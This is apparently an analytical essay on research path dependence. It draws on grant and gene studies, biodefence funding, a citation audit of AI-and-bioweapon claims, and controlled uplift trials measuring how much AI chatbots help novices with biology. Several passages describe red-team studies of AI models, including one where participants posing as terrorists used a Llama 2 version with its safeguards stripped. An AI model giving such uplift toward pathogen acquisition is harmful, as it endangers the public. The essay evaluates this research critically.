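Heinze and colleagues interpret the gap between an 89% chance and a 1.5% chance as very strong path dependence. But 70 of the 83 projects from the first phase continued into the second, so many of the repeat wins were renewals of the same project. Large departments also have more people who can prepare a bid. The comparison includes every subject, so some of those counted as losers may never have applied. Unlike the Dutch study, this one doesn't compare winners with applicants who narrowly lost.

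The Excellence Initiative also seems to have rewarded an existing hierarchy among universities more than it created one. Those that eventually won all three types of funding on offer already had 42% more professors than average in 1995, and in 2018 they had 45% more. Heinze and colleagues found persistence in where the money went, which doesn't show that research topics persisted, because a chemistry department could win twice and study completely different things each time.

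### Why most genes go unstudied

Human genes allow a better test than AI risks of whether research gets stuck on the same topics. About 20,000 human genes code for proteins, the list is nearly complete, and anyone can count the papers about each one. AI risks have no such list, so nobody knows how many categories are missing. Research on genes is highly concentrated, with about 5% of them accounting for half of the publications.

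Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tried to predict how many papers each gene had from its physical, chemical and biological properties alone. They trained a statistical model on some genes and tested it on others. With 430 properties, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. With just 15 properties, the correlation was 0.61. Those 15 include the length of the gene, how much RNA and protein cells make from it, and whether the protein repels water. Many of them affect how easily a laboratory can detect and handle a gene's products with traditional methods, so ease of study could explain a good part of the pattern without any feedback loop. However, some of the 15, such as those that measure how badly mutations in the gene are tolerated, can also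 indicate that a gene is important and therefore worth studying.

When Stoeger and colleagues gave the model the year of the first paper on each gene, the correlation rose to 0.75. The 16% of genes that had appeared in the literature by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the papers published in 2015. The number of papers on the equivalent genes in animals and microbes mattered even more, bringing the correlation to 0.87. Earlier work on a gene in flies or yeast gave researchers methods and a reason to look for the human version.

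Genes that are easy to detect tend to be found first, so the effect of an early start is hard to separate from the effect of tractability. Gene families help a little, because their members are chemically similar. The first member that researchers named usually has more papers than the second, as with AKT1 and AKT2. This suggests that coming first is an advantage in itself, although the first member may also have been easier to find.

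Importance also explains some of the attention. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a disease or trait in a genome-wide study, but they received about thirteen times as much attention. NIH spending per gene followed a similar pattern. Stoeger and colleagues could predict it with a correlation of 0.70 from the genes' properties and the dates of early work on other species, but with a correlation of only 0.43 from what was known about each gene's role in disease. Combining the two raised the correlation only to 0.73. Even NIH grants meant for exploratory or innovative research showed the same imbalance.

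This is probably the closest match in any science to what critics say about AI risk, that spending tracks ease of study and past attention better than known harm. But knowledge of harm is also uneven, because a gene that nobody has studied has few known links to disease. A funder who went only by those links would neglect it too.

### Where the neglected genes drop out

Newer methods test thousands of genes at once, so their results should not depend on which genes scientists already know. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) checked what happened to the results of 909 such studies. If understudied genes rarely came up as "hits" (genes with a statistically significant result in the experiment), their neglect would be easy to defend.

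Little-studied genes often came up in experiments. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 different genes were hits at least once, and as a group they were no better studied than human genes in general. The titles and abstracts of the resulting papers mentioned only 161 of them, and those 161 were much better studied than average. Researchers had dropped the unfamiliar genes between finishing the experiments and writing them up. Later papers that cited these studies either kept to similarly well-known genes or corrected the bias slightly.

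The 18,295 hits included nearly every human gene, so being a hit is weak evidence of a gene's importance, and most hits had to be left out of the abstracts. Which hits the authors chose to mention there is more informative. Other methods gave the same general result, although hits in genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a particular disease or trait, already leaned towards well-studied genes.

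Richardson and colleagues found that papers on less-studied genes have tended to collect more citations since 2001, although authors might reasonably worry that nobody will cite them. Studies that test the whole genome at once showed no such advantage, so their authors had little to gain or lose in citations by mentioning an unfamiliar gene in the abstract.

Richardson and colleagues then compared 45 possible reasons for choosing one hit over another. The number of existing papers about a gene was the most informative of the reasons measured on a scale. Among the yes-or-no reasons, the most informative was whether a large public catalogue offered a plasmid for the gene (a ready-made loop of DNA that laboratories use to work with it). The researchers suspect that plasmids are available because many groups already study those genes and make the materials they need. If so, past attention produces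 tools that make the next study easier, so tractability and path dependence are not really rival explanations.

### New disease, familiar genes

The COVID-19 pandemic suddenly changed what biologists wanted to know. Stoeger and Amaral (2020), in *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, examined 10,395 research papers on the virus that mentioned at least one human gene. By then, four genome-wide studies had listed genes that might be involved in infection. Between 56% and 71% of the genes on each list had not appeared in the COVID-19 literature. Before the pandemic, the typical gene that did appear had been studied more than 80% of human genes had.

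Papers also concentrated on the genes that appeared in the literature first. The first 100 were 29% more likely than the other genes in the literature to be on one of the four lists, but papers mentioned them about 31 times as often. Their share of attention fell at first and then levelled off at roughly 45%.

Some of this was sensible. The most mentioned gene makes the protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The second makes a common blood marker of inflammation, and Stoeger and Amaral acknowledge the limitation that a paper could mention it without investigating it. In an emergency, it also makes sense to start with genes for which drugs and antibodies already exist. The papers spanned less than a year, which was too little time for follow-up work on unfamiliar genes. Stoeger and Amaral expected the less-studied half of the genes to catch up, but only over several years.

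*Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the neglected genes are inherently harder to study. It compares the 500 most studied genes with a random sample from the less-studied half. Genes in the second group were about a quarter as active on average across the body's tissues, and their activity was more often confined to a few tissues. They also tended to be evolutionarily younger, so many may lack a close equivalent in laboratory animals. When these features were analyzed together across 17,353 genes, activity had the strongest association with the number of papers on a gene. Gene age had a weaker association, and confinement to a few tissues added very little.

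Eswaran and colleagues conclude that the neglected genes are plausibly harder to work on, but they did not measure how hard. Their results also fit the view that neglected genes matter less. Natural selection has tolerated more changes in the proteins of the less-studied group, which may mean that less depends on them. Disease databases can't settle whether neglected genes matter less, because well-studied genes accumulate more recorded links to disease, a circularity that Eswaran and colleagues point out.

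### Money that arrives from outside

Funders don't choose which genes to support at random, so the gene studies cannot fully separate cause from effect. A funding change triggered by an event outside science comes closer to doing so, because it has little to do with earlier findings. In late 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected at least 22 people in the United States, five of whom died, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of the NIH that handles this research, spent $200 million on biodefence in 2001 and an average of about $1.6 billion a year afterwards. Most of the increase came in a single step. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* reported a rise from $270 million in the 2002 fiscal year to at least $1.5 billion in 2003.

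The money did produce papers. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications* found a significant increase after 2000 and suggests the letters as a cause. But each dollar bought much less than before. *Pathogen Security* recounts a study by Dias and colleagues, who counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002:

| Subject of research | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
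|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (comparison) | 26 | 17 |

The decline in papers per dollar for *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium that the new security rules for dangerous pathogens did not cover, suggests that research was becoming more expensive anyway. Even after allowing for that, a paper on anthrax cost almost four times as much as before, and one on Ebola about one and a half times as much. The security rules probably contributed to these increases. A shift towards more expensive kinds of research may have contributed too, but Dias and colleagues did not examine this.

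If funders had been responding to how much evidence their grants produced, a fall this large should have led them to spend less on anthrax. But the institute's biodefence budget stayed high, which suggests that fear of another attack sustained the funding more than the growing number of papers did. Interest that came before the evidence would explain this better than a feedback loop would.

Biodefence can't properly test for lock-in, which would mean checking whether the work continued after the money stopped, because the money continued for years. Accounts from about a decade after the attacks also differ on whether the work lasted. *The rise and fall of bioterrorism research*, a 2012 editorial in The Lancet Infectious Diseases, described a time when the subject had dominated academic and clinical conferences, and its title implies that this time was over. Scientific American reported that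 a one-man project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on identifying people from damaged DNA, had grown into a large research group. That work lasted at least partly because it found another use, as American expertise from this period had by then helped to identify victims of mass atrocities abroad.

Influenza is a clearer case of attention that faded. Before 2009, researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year on the H1N1 strain. *Evolutionary trajectory and co-infection dynamics of human influenza A(H1N1) virus (2000–2025)* describes a surge in papers after the 2009 pandemic, a peak in 2011 and a gradual decline to a relatively low level from 2016 onwards. Attention fell after the emergency passed, despite thousands of new findings. The analysis did not track funding, so it cannot show whether funding or interest declined first.

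### How far a grant can move a scientist

Funders can also create a small shock on purpose. The NIH sometimes calls for proposals on a topic it chooses, and Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. Even a small change of topic required a substantial amount. According to an American Economic Association summary, scientists responded much more readily to calls that were close to their existing work. Targeted calls may still be worth the money, because Myers found that they seemed to attract more productive scientists.

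Research on tropical diseases also grew slowly after new funding arrived. The Gates Foundation and others began to put new money into neglected tropical diseases around 2000, but *Spatiotemporal analysis of tropical disease research* found that the share of medical papers about the tropical diseases it covered only started to rise in about 2005 to 2007, and then slowly. A funder who judged such a programme after three years might have concluded that the topic was a dead end.

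### From genes and grants to AI risk

The Dutch and British studies show an advantage for people who win grants, which those people could take to another topic. Myers's results suggest that few would do so unless someone paid them well. If successful researchers mostly stay on their topic, their personal advantage also becomes an advantage for the topic, even if no funder favours it. Recruiting political scientists and economists who already study institutions would probably be a cheaper way to build up research on structural risk than redirecting biologists.

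The gene studies suggest that some of the inequality between AI risk categories would return even if their funding started again from nothing. An uplift study has a clear outcome, while a study of how AI changes the balance of power between governments may not. Part of what looks like lock-in is therefore probably a difference in how easy the categories are to study. But the plasmids are a reason to think this difference can change. A risk category may be easy to study partly because earlier grants paid for its test questions, the training of its specialists and the development of its methods. Paying for the same things in a neglected category, before expecting findings from it, would show how much of the difference comes from the subject itself. Judging by research on tropical diseases, that could take five years or more.

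## A citation audit of claims about AI and biological weapons

The researchers who counted papers about genes and chemicals did not assess how good each paper was. But a category can also gain attention when people cite papers that contain little evidence as though they contained a lot. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn looked for this in the debate about AI and biological weapons. For *Propaganda or Science*, a long post on the forum LessWrong in early November 2023, 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk in one policy paper.

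The policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), argued that some AI models likely to appear in the near future would be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first. Anyone can download and modify an open-source model, so users can strip its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. The paper listed help with biological weapons as one of several dangers, alongside cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and political manipulation.

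1a3orn first tested whether the sources gave evidence that a language model provides, or will provide, information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, such as from a search engine or a textbook. The second test was whether missing information is a real obstacle to making a biological weapon. The main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little. Similarly, if knowledge is only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a chatbot can remove at most that 0.1%.

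### Background, company statements and research papers

1a3orn sorted the citations into three groups. Some were background material, such as two papers on language models that plan chemistry experiments. In one of these, human experts built 17 specialised tools for the model, which makes it hard to say how much danger the model adds by itself. Another background source, a statement from a meeting organised by Helena Biosecurity, mostly cited government documents.

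The next group came from AI companies. Anthropic had reported that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than with internet access alone. Anthropic called the effect "likely small today" but thought the risk could become real within two to three years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress much the same. 1a3orn called these statements "more than zero evidence" and the best in the set, but Anthropic had not published the data behind them. Nobody outside the company could tell, for example, whether the experts had also spent 150 hours trying to find the same information online.

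1a3orn also accused Seger and colleagues of overstating what OpenAI had reported about GPT-4. Their paper said that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds, but 1a3orn found only a remark about compounds that were already "publicly available online". A commenter who checked the longer passage disagreed with 1a3orn and thought the passage did support the paper's wording.

That left two research papers. One was an overview of how chatbots and specialised biological software might be misused. It reported no experiments, called the risks largely speculative and left open whether chatbots teach dangerous material better than search engines. The other reported the only experiment that the policy paper cited on the question.

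### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and described in general terms how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

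No group tried the same task without a chatbot, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots added. The methods section calls the work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", but some people who cited it left out that caution. Seger and colleagues used the exercise twice to support claims about what models could do. 1a3orn found that the overview paper and the Helena statement also cited it, as did a widely read report on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Three of the policy paper's references could therefore lead a reader back to this one exercise.

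The class would have been reassuring if the chatbots had refused every question or answered with nonsense, so 1a3orn went slightly too far in arguing that research like this will give the same result whatever the truth is. But the chatbots could be expected to succeed whether or not they are more useful than a search engine, so their success was less informative than failure would have been. This is also a problem for the correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed for police patrols, which divides the number of findings by the number of searches. The correction works only if a search can find nothing, and a study that is almost certain to report something alarming makes its category look productive however small the danger.

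While 1a3orn was writing, a team that included two of the same authors published a larger exercise, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The team gave 17 participants two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one without. The participants, whose knowledge of biology ranged from none to graduate level, posed as terrorists trying to obtain a historical virus and could also search the web. The version with safeguards usually refused, and the other usually tried to help. Nobody gathered all the necessary information within one to three hours, though one participant came close.

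The experiment does compare a model with safeguards to one without, and it shows that removing them is cheap and effective. But again, no group had the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues had drawn up the list of necessary information from published sources, so they knew that an expert could find it without a chatbot. They answered this objection in the paper by arguing that models make such information easier to find and understand, and that people are more likely to attempt things that look easy. 1a3orn replied that the same argument would also have counted against search engines if they had been invented in 2020.

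A co-author who worked at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio replied under the post that the team had considered including a group limited to web search but decided against it. The co-author agreed that the experiment did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but stood by the conclusion about future models, and argued that a chatbot can act as a cheap tutor who answers follow-up questions, which a textbook cannot do. The co-author also asked whether sceptics would bet that language models will have almost no effect on ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years, and if not, why weapons research should be different. Other commenters thought that practical laboratory skills were the harder part. The co-author replied that a tutor helps with those too, but neither side had an experiment that could settle the question.

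### Future models and evidence that nobody can publish

The best defence of Seger and colleagues is that they were writing about future models. They stated that present capabilities arguably fell short of the most extreme risks, and themselves quoted Anthropic's phrase "likely small today". In a footnote, they added that they did not claim existing models were too risky and made no prediction about the next generation. Several commenters therefore thought 1a3orn's charge of vastly misrepresenting the evidence was unfair, though one still accepted "more advocacy than science" as a roughly accurate, if exaggerated, description of such work.

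1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but pointed out that the policy paper is inconsistent about it. In the main text, Seger and colleagues call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks, and they recommend that governments and developers act now. Read with the footnote, their conclusion is close to a truism, because nobody thinks developers should release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. Otherwise, it needs evidence about how quickly the danger will grow, and a classroom exercise with 2023 chatbots provides very little.

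People could later check Anthropic's forecast against events. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to substantially increasing the risk of biological terrorism. A month later, a little under two years after its forecast, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Both companies were judging their own models, so this is not independent confirmation. Still, a poorly documented claim can turn out to be right, and an audit tests the documentation.

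Another defence was that researchers cannot publish their best evidence. A second SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed that none of the papers showed an increase in risk from current models. But the employee wrote that people in biosecurity have often based their views partly on examples that would be dangerous to share, such as realistic ways for a non-expert to obtain a virus. The employee acknowledged that when someone misunderstands a secret example, nobody can correct them.

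In reply, 1a3orn argued that organisations seeking laws on the basis of secret information should meet a higher standard in everything they publish, and should pay informed critics to work with them. The employee answered that security laws often depend on information that only intelligence agencies have. A citation audit cannot distinguish a field that withholds good evidence from one that has none. If the secret evidence is good, funders who have seen it may be responding to a real difference in risk rather than to self-reinforcing attention.

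### Who paid for the papers

The most serious charge was about money. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of work on AI risk and biosecurity, had supported most of the organisations in the chain of citations. 1a3orn listed these amounts:

| Recipient | Connection to the citations | Funding from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Published the policy paper | At least $5 million |
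| Center for AI Safety | Cited the classroom exercise | At least $4 million |
| SecureBio | Employed two authors of the classroom exercise | About $1.4 million |
| Helena | Organised the meeting that produced the statement | $500,000 |
| Author of the overview paper | Wrote about misuse of chatbots and biological software | $77,000 |

1a3orn offered two explanations. The funder might have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, and paid for experiments that happened to lack a control group and whose results other grantees then overstated. Or it might have wanted papers to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn allowed that the truth could lie in between.

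The amounts are mostly for supporting whole organisations, so they do not show what any of the papers cost. The one-hour class cannot have cost much, and it seems to have been influential because it was the first experiment on a subject that people already wanted to write about. This fits the explanation that interest came before the evidence. One commenter similarly suggested that researchers may have become convinced of the danger for other reasons and then promoted tests that provide little evidence about it.

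A commenter who had worked for eighteen months at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy doubted that the funder had asked for this research. The commenter could recall only one project the funder had initiated, and thought that its grantees generally chose their own topics. This testimony is useful, but a funder can influence conclusions without giving instructions, by choosing people who already hold a view.

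The charge is harder to reconcile with research that the same funder supported but that reached the opposite conclusion. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, acknowledges grants from Open Philanthropy and argues that poorly resourced attackers cannot produce a catastrophic biological agent. In Montague's model, the hardest step is testing how a new organism spreads in the real world, and AI does little to help with that. Montague concludes that restricting access to biological tools would bring little security, and that governments should look for the large programmes that a serious attempt would require.

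1a3orn had praised a paper with this argument by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Montague also worked, so it was probably the same one. 1a3orn could find no mention of it on the two main forums for discussing these risks. Seger and colleagues may have had little chance to cite it, since both papers date from 2023. If that neglect was typical, the selection happened after the funding, when people decided which results to read and repeat. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a possible reason. It summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues that describes close networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone in the AI safety community comes to think alike.

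A second case is more telling because 1a3orn commented on it before the result was known. The research organisation RAND was preparing to compare teams that had a chatbot and the internet with teams that had only the internet. 1a3orn was suspicious of the study, partly because Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15 million, and also complained that the rules barred printed material, which would give a chatbot trained on textbooks an unfair advantage. Both were reasons to expect a finding that chatbots help, but RAND found no statistically significant difference between the teams. So Open Philanthropy's funding did not guarantee an alarming result when the study was designed in a way that could show no effect.

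### Later reviews of the same literature

Other researchers soon reached similar conclusions about the quality of the evidence. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues assessed how well studies establish marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what is already possible. They found that Gopal and colleagues had made no comparison with information on the internet and had not examined their assumptions about future models. Evidence was weak outside biology too. The assessment covered several kinds of misuse, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a report on a meeting about open AI, notes that it found the evidence lacking in many cases.

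Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the biological studies in more detail and judged them to be at an early stage and often speculative. They compared four experiments with chatbots, and only the classroom exercise lacked an internet baseline, so researchers had begun to fix that flaw within about a year. They also noted that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in the other three, which makes those three less independent of each other than they appear. Some of the reviewers worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models and could lose from restrictions.

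Larger studies of citations have not checked whether the cited works support the claims. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) grouped 3,437 documents by shared sources and found ten clusters that largely matched the major risks. This method shows what researchers write about, but it would produce much the same cluster whether the research rested on one weak experiment or twenty good ones. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) comes closer to 1a3orn's concern about money. It reports, from about 49,800 AI papers, that industry-funded research has become more insular in its citations. However, it concerns company funding and AI research in general, and it cautions against treating citation measures as measures of value.

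Citation counts are also hard to interpret. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses co-authorship instead, partly because citations are a noisy sign of how readers received a work. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) still lists Gopal and colleagues among its references. An automated count would treat that citation the same way whether it was there as support, as background or as an example to improve on.

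The complaint has continued despite better experiments. Researchers have since run controlled trials, including one in a real laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked experts how the laboratory results changed their views, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Yet in 2026 Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* still described the gravest warnings as resting on limited evidence. GovAI, which published the audited policy paper, has addressed some of the criticism. Its *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives estimates of expected deaths with wide ranges, which outside experts and forecasters reviewed, and stresses the need for better underlying evidence.

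### Which links the audit supports

1a3orn's audit most strongly supports the claim that evidence raises a category's salience. It traces how one small exercise came to be cited in policy documents whose readers would have had little reason to suspect how small it was. But salience also had another source, since Peppin and colleagues attribute governments' interest partly to media reports featuring influential figures such as company executives. In the discussion of *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a repost of the audit on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought it fair that people had made strong statements to make the risk salient before anyone had time to study it. On that account, people drew attention to the risk first and expected evidence to follow.

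The audit offers weaker support for the claim that funding produces evidence. Open Philanthropy's grantees produced papers, but 1a3orn's main complaint was that these contained hardly any evidence, and nobody has shown that the papers depended on the grants. The post gives grant totals but doesn't compare funding before and after the papers appeared, so it cannot show that attention to the risk brought in more money. It also doesn't compare biology with other risk categories, so it cannot show whether funders prefer measurable risks or whether unfunded risks go unnoticed.

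One policy paper is also a very small sample. 1a3orn treated it as representative because people in AI policy had praised it, but a commenter pointed out that all four of those people had helped write it. One co-author added that they had not really praised it, and had mostly said they were pleased to have contributed. The co-author still considered the criticism of the biological sources valid. 1a3orn suspected that the paper's citations on other subjects were just as weak, but could not examine them all without being paid. If they were, thin sourcing would be a general habit of policy writing, and we could infer little from it about biological risk in particular. Someone could test this by auditing a policy paper on structural risk in the same way.

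## Controlled trials of AI help with biology

Since 2024, researchers have published controlled trials of AI help with biology. Unlike the classroom exercise of 2023, these trials can show either that AI helps or that it doesn't, so they test whether funded research on biological misuse simply produces reasons to spend more on it.

An uplift study works like a drug trial. Researchers usually divide participants at random into two groups and give both the same task, time limit and internet access, but give only one group AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so AI is the likely cause of any difference in results larger than chance would usually produce. In the best trials, graders do not know who had AI, and researchers register their main measure in advance so that they cannot later pick whichever one came out well.

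In the first two large trials, both from 2024, participants gave written answers. RAND had small teams plan a biological attack. Teams using one AI model scored slightly higher than teams with only the internet, and teams using another scored slightly lower. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, accuracy scores were higher by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant.

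For a while after that, the trials that AI companies published were small. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. The list is incomplete, since it omits OpenAI's 2024 study. Each group in Anthropic's trial had eight to ten people, who spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon.

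### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the largest trial, participants did laboratory work instead of writing plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial in full, and *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is a shorter account by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran it. The trial recruited 153 people from the Boston area, compared with ten or fewer in earlier laboratory studies. No participant had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. From June to August 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

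The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The internet group had search engines, videos and online textbooks, but firewalls blocked all known AI tools. Before the assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using AI. They also had safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. Each person worked alone and had to find out which methods to use and which supplies to request. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

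The five tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three. Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
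| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but only the difference in growing cells came close to statistical significance. That difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. In that subgroup, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. This comparison is weaker because people who keep attending may differ from people who stop, and having AI may affect who stops. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

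Hong and colleagues then split the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps follow one another, so a person who starts well is counted again at each later step. Still, it suggests that AI helped people start and get further, even if it did not help them finish.

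Participants with AI and those without it both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavy AI users were not significantly more likely than light users to succeed at growing cells.

### Why so few successes leave the answer wide

Only nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky people could change the result. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but two more successes would have raised it to 7.8% and made AI look slightly helpful. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

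Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group finishing. A trial of this size would be very likely to detect a gap that large. With only five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level on the test Hong and colleagues used. They estimate that at these low rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

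To learn more from the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. The cell-growing task provides more information than the core tasks as a whole, because a task that about half the people complete is more informative than one that almost everybody fails. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. They chose this analysis after the low success rates had become a problem, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

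"No significant effect" and "probably a modest benefit" therefore both describe the trial accurately. It provides good evidence that AI from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence on whether AI helped them a little. It also can't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory, because participants had all the equipment and supplies they needed and didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

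A common explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot easily put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) attributes the result partly to the AI models. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task, in which people had to make some choices at a computer before doing anything by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones.

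Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. This gives a success rate of 41% for the practical part, compared with 21% for 12 out of 56. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues recognise that 41% is a best case, because nobody knows how the people who chose wrongly would have done at the practical part. The reanalysis is still a good reason to expect newer models to help more, although only a new trial could confirm it.

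Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it. The trial partly supports this, because 55% of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which people had expected to be hard without a teacher. But if beginners can learn this from videos, AI has less to add.

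### Novices at a computer

A second study from February 2026 found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, novices with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, compared with more than 17% for those who also had AI.

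The study describes this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds rose from about one right answer for every 19 wrong to about one for every five, which means accuracy rose a little more than threefold. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the improvement.

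The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, everyone had received the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to find, and the researchers had accidentally omitted part of the instructions. Experts had tried four of the sets with only the internet, and novices with AI beat them on three. However, the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

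The study is also less solid than its statistics suggest. The results for six of the eight sets, the written and multiple-choice ones, come from just ten people in subjects such as English and philosophy, who switched between working with and without AI. Some of the 57 had experience of testing AI models, which could have made them better than ordinary users at getting help from AI. These weaknesses make the size of the effect uncertain, but they probably do not account for all of it.

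AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, the models scored 0.49 and the AI-assisted novices scored 0.25. Some novices apparently ignored good advice or never asked for it. A model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is therefore a poor measure of how much it will help a person, even when the person's task is to answer written questions.

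This study and the laboratory trial can both be right, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from keeping cells alive. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

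The contrast between the two studies matters more to the argument about funding than either result. With 2025 models, a funder would have got an alarming answer from tests at a computer but a mild one from laboratory work. Computer tests are quicker to run, so a preference for convenient studies would have made the subject look more alarming, even if every researcher was honest and every study had a comparison group.

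### Biologists with doctorates

In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of its model Claude Mythos Preview with more skilled participants. Biologists with doctorates, but without experience in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete plan for recreating a known virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the plan fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and their plans were significantly better than those of the six who had only the internet.

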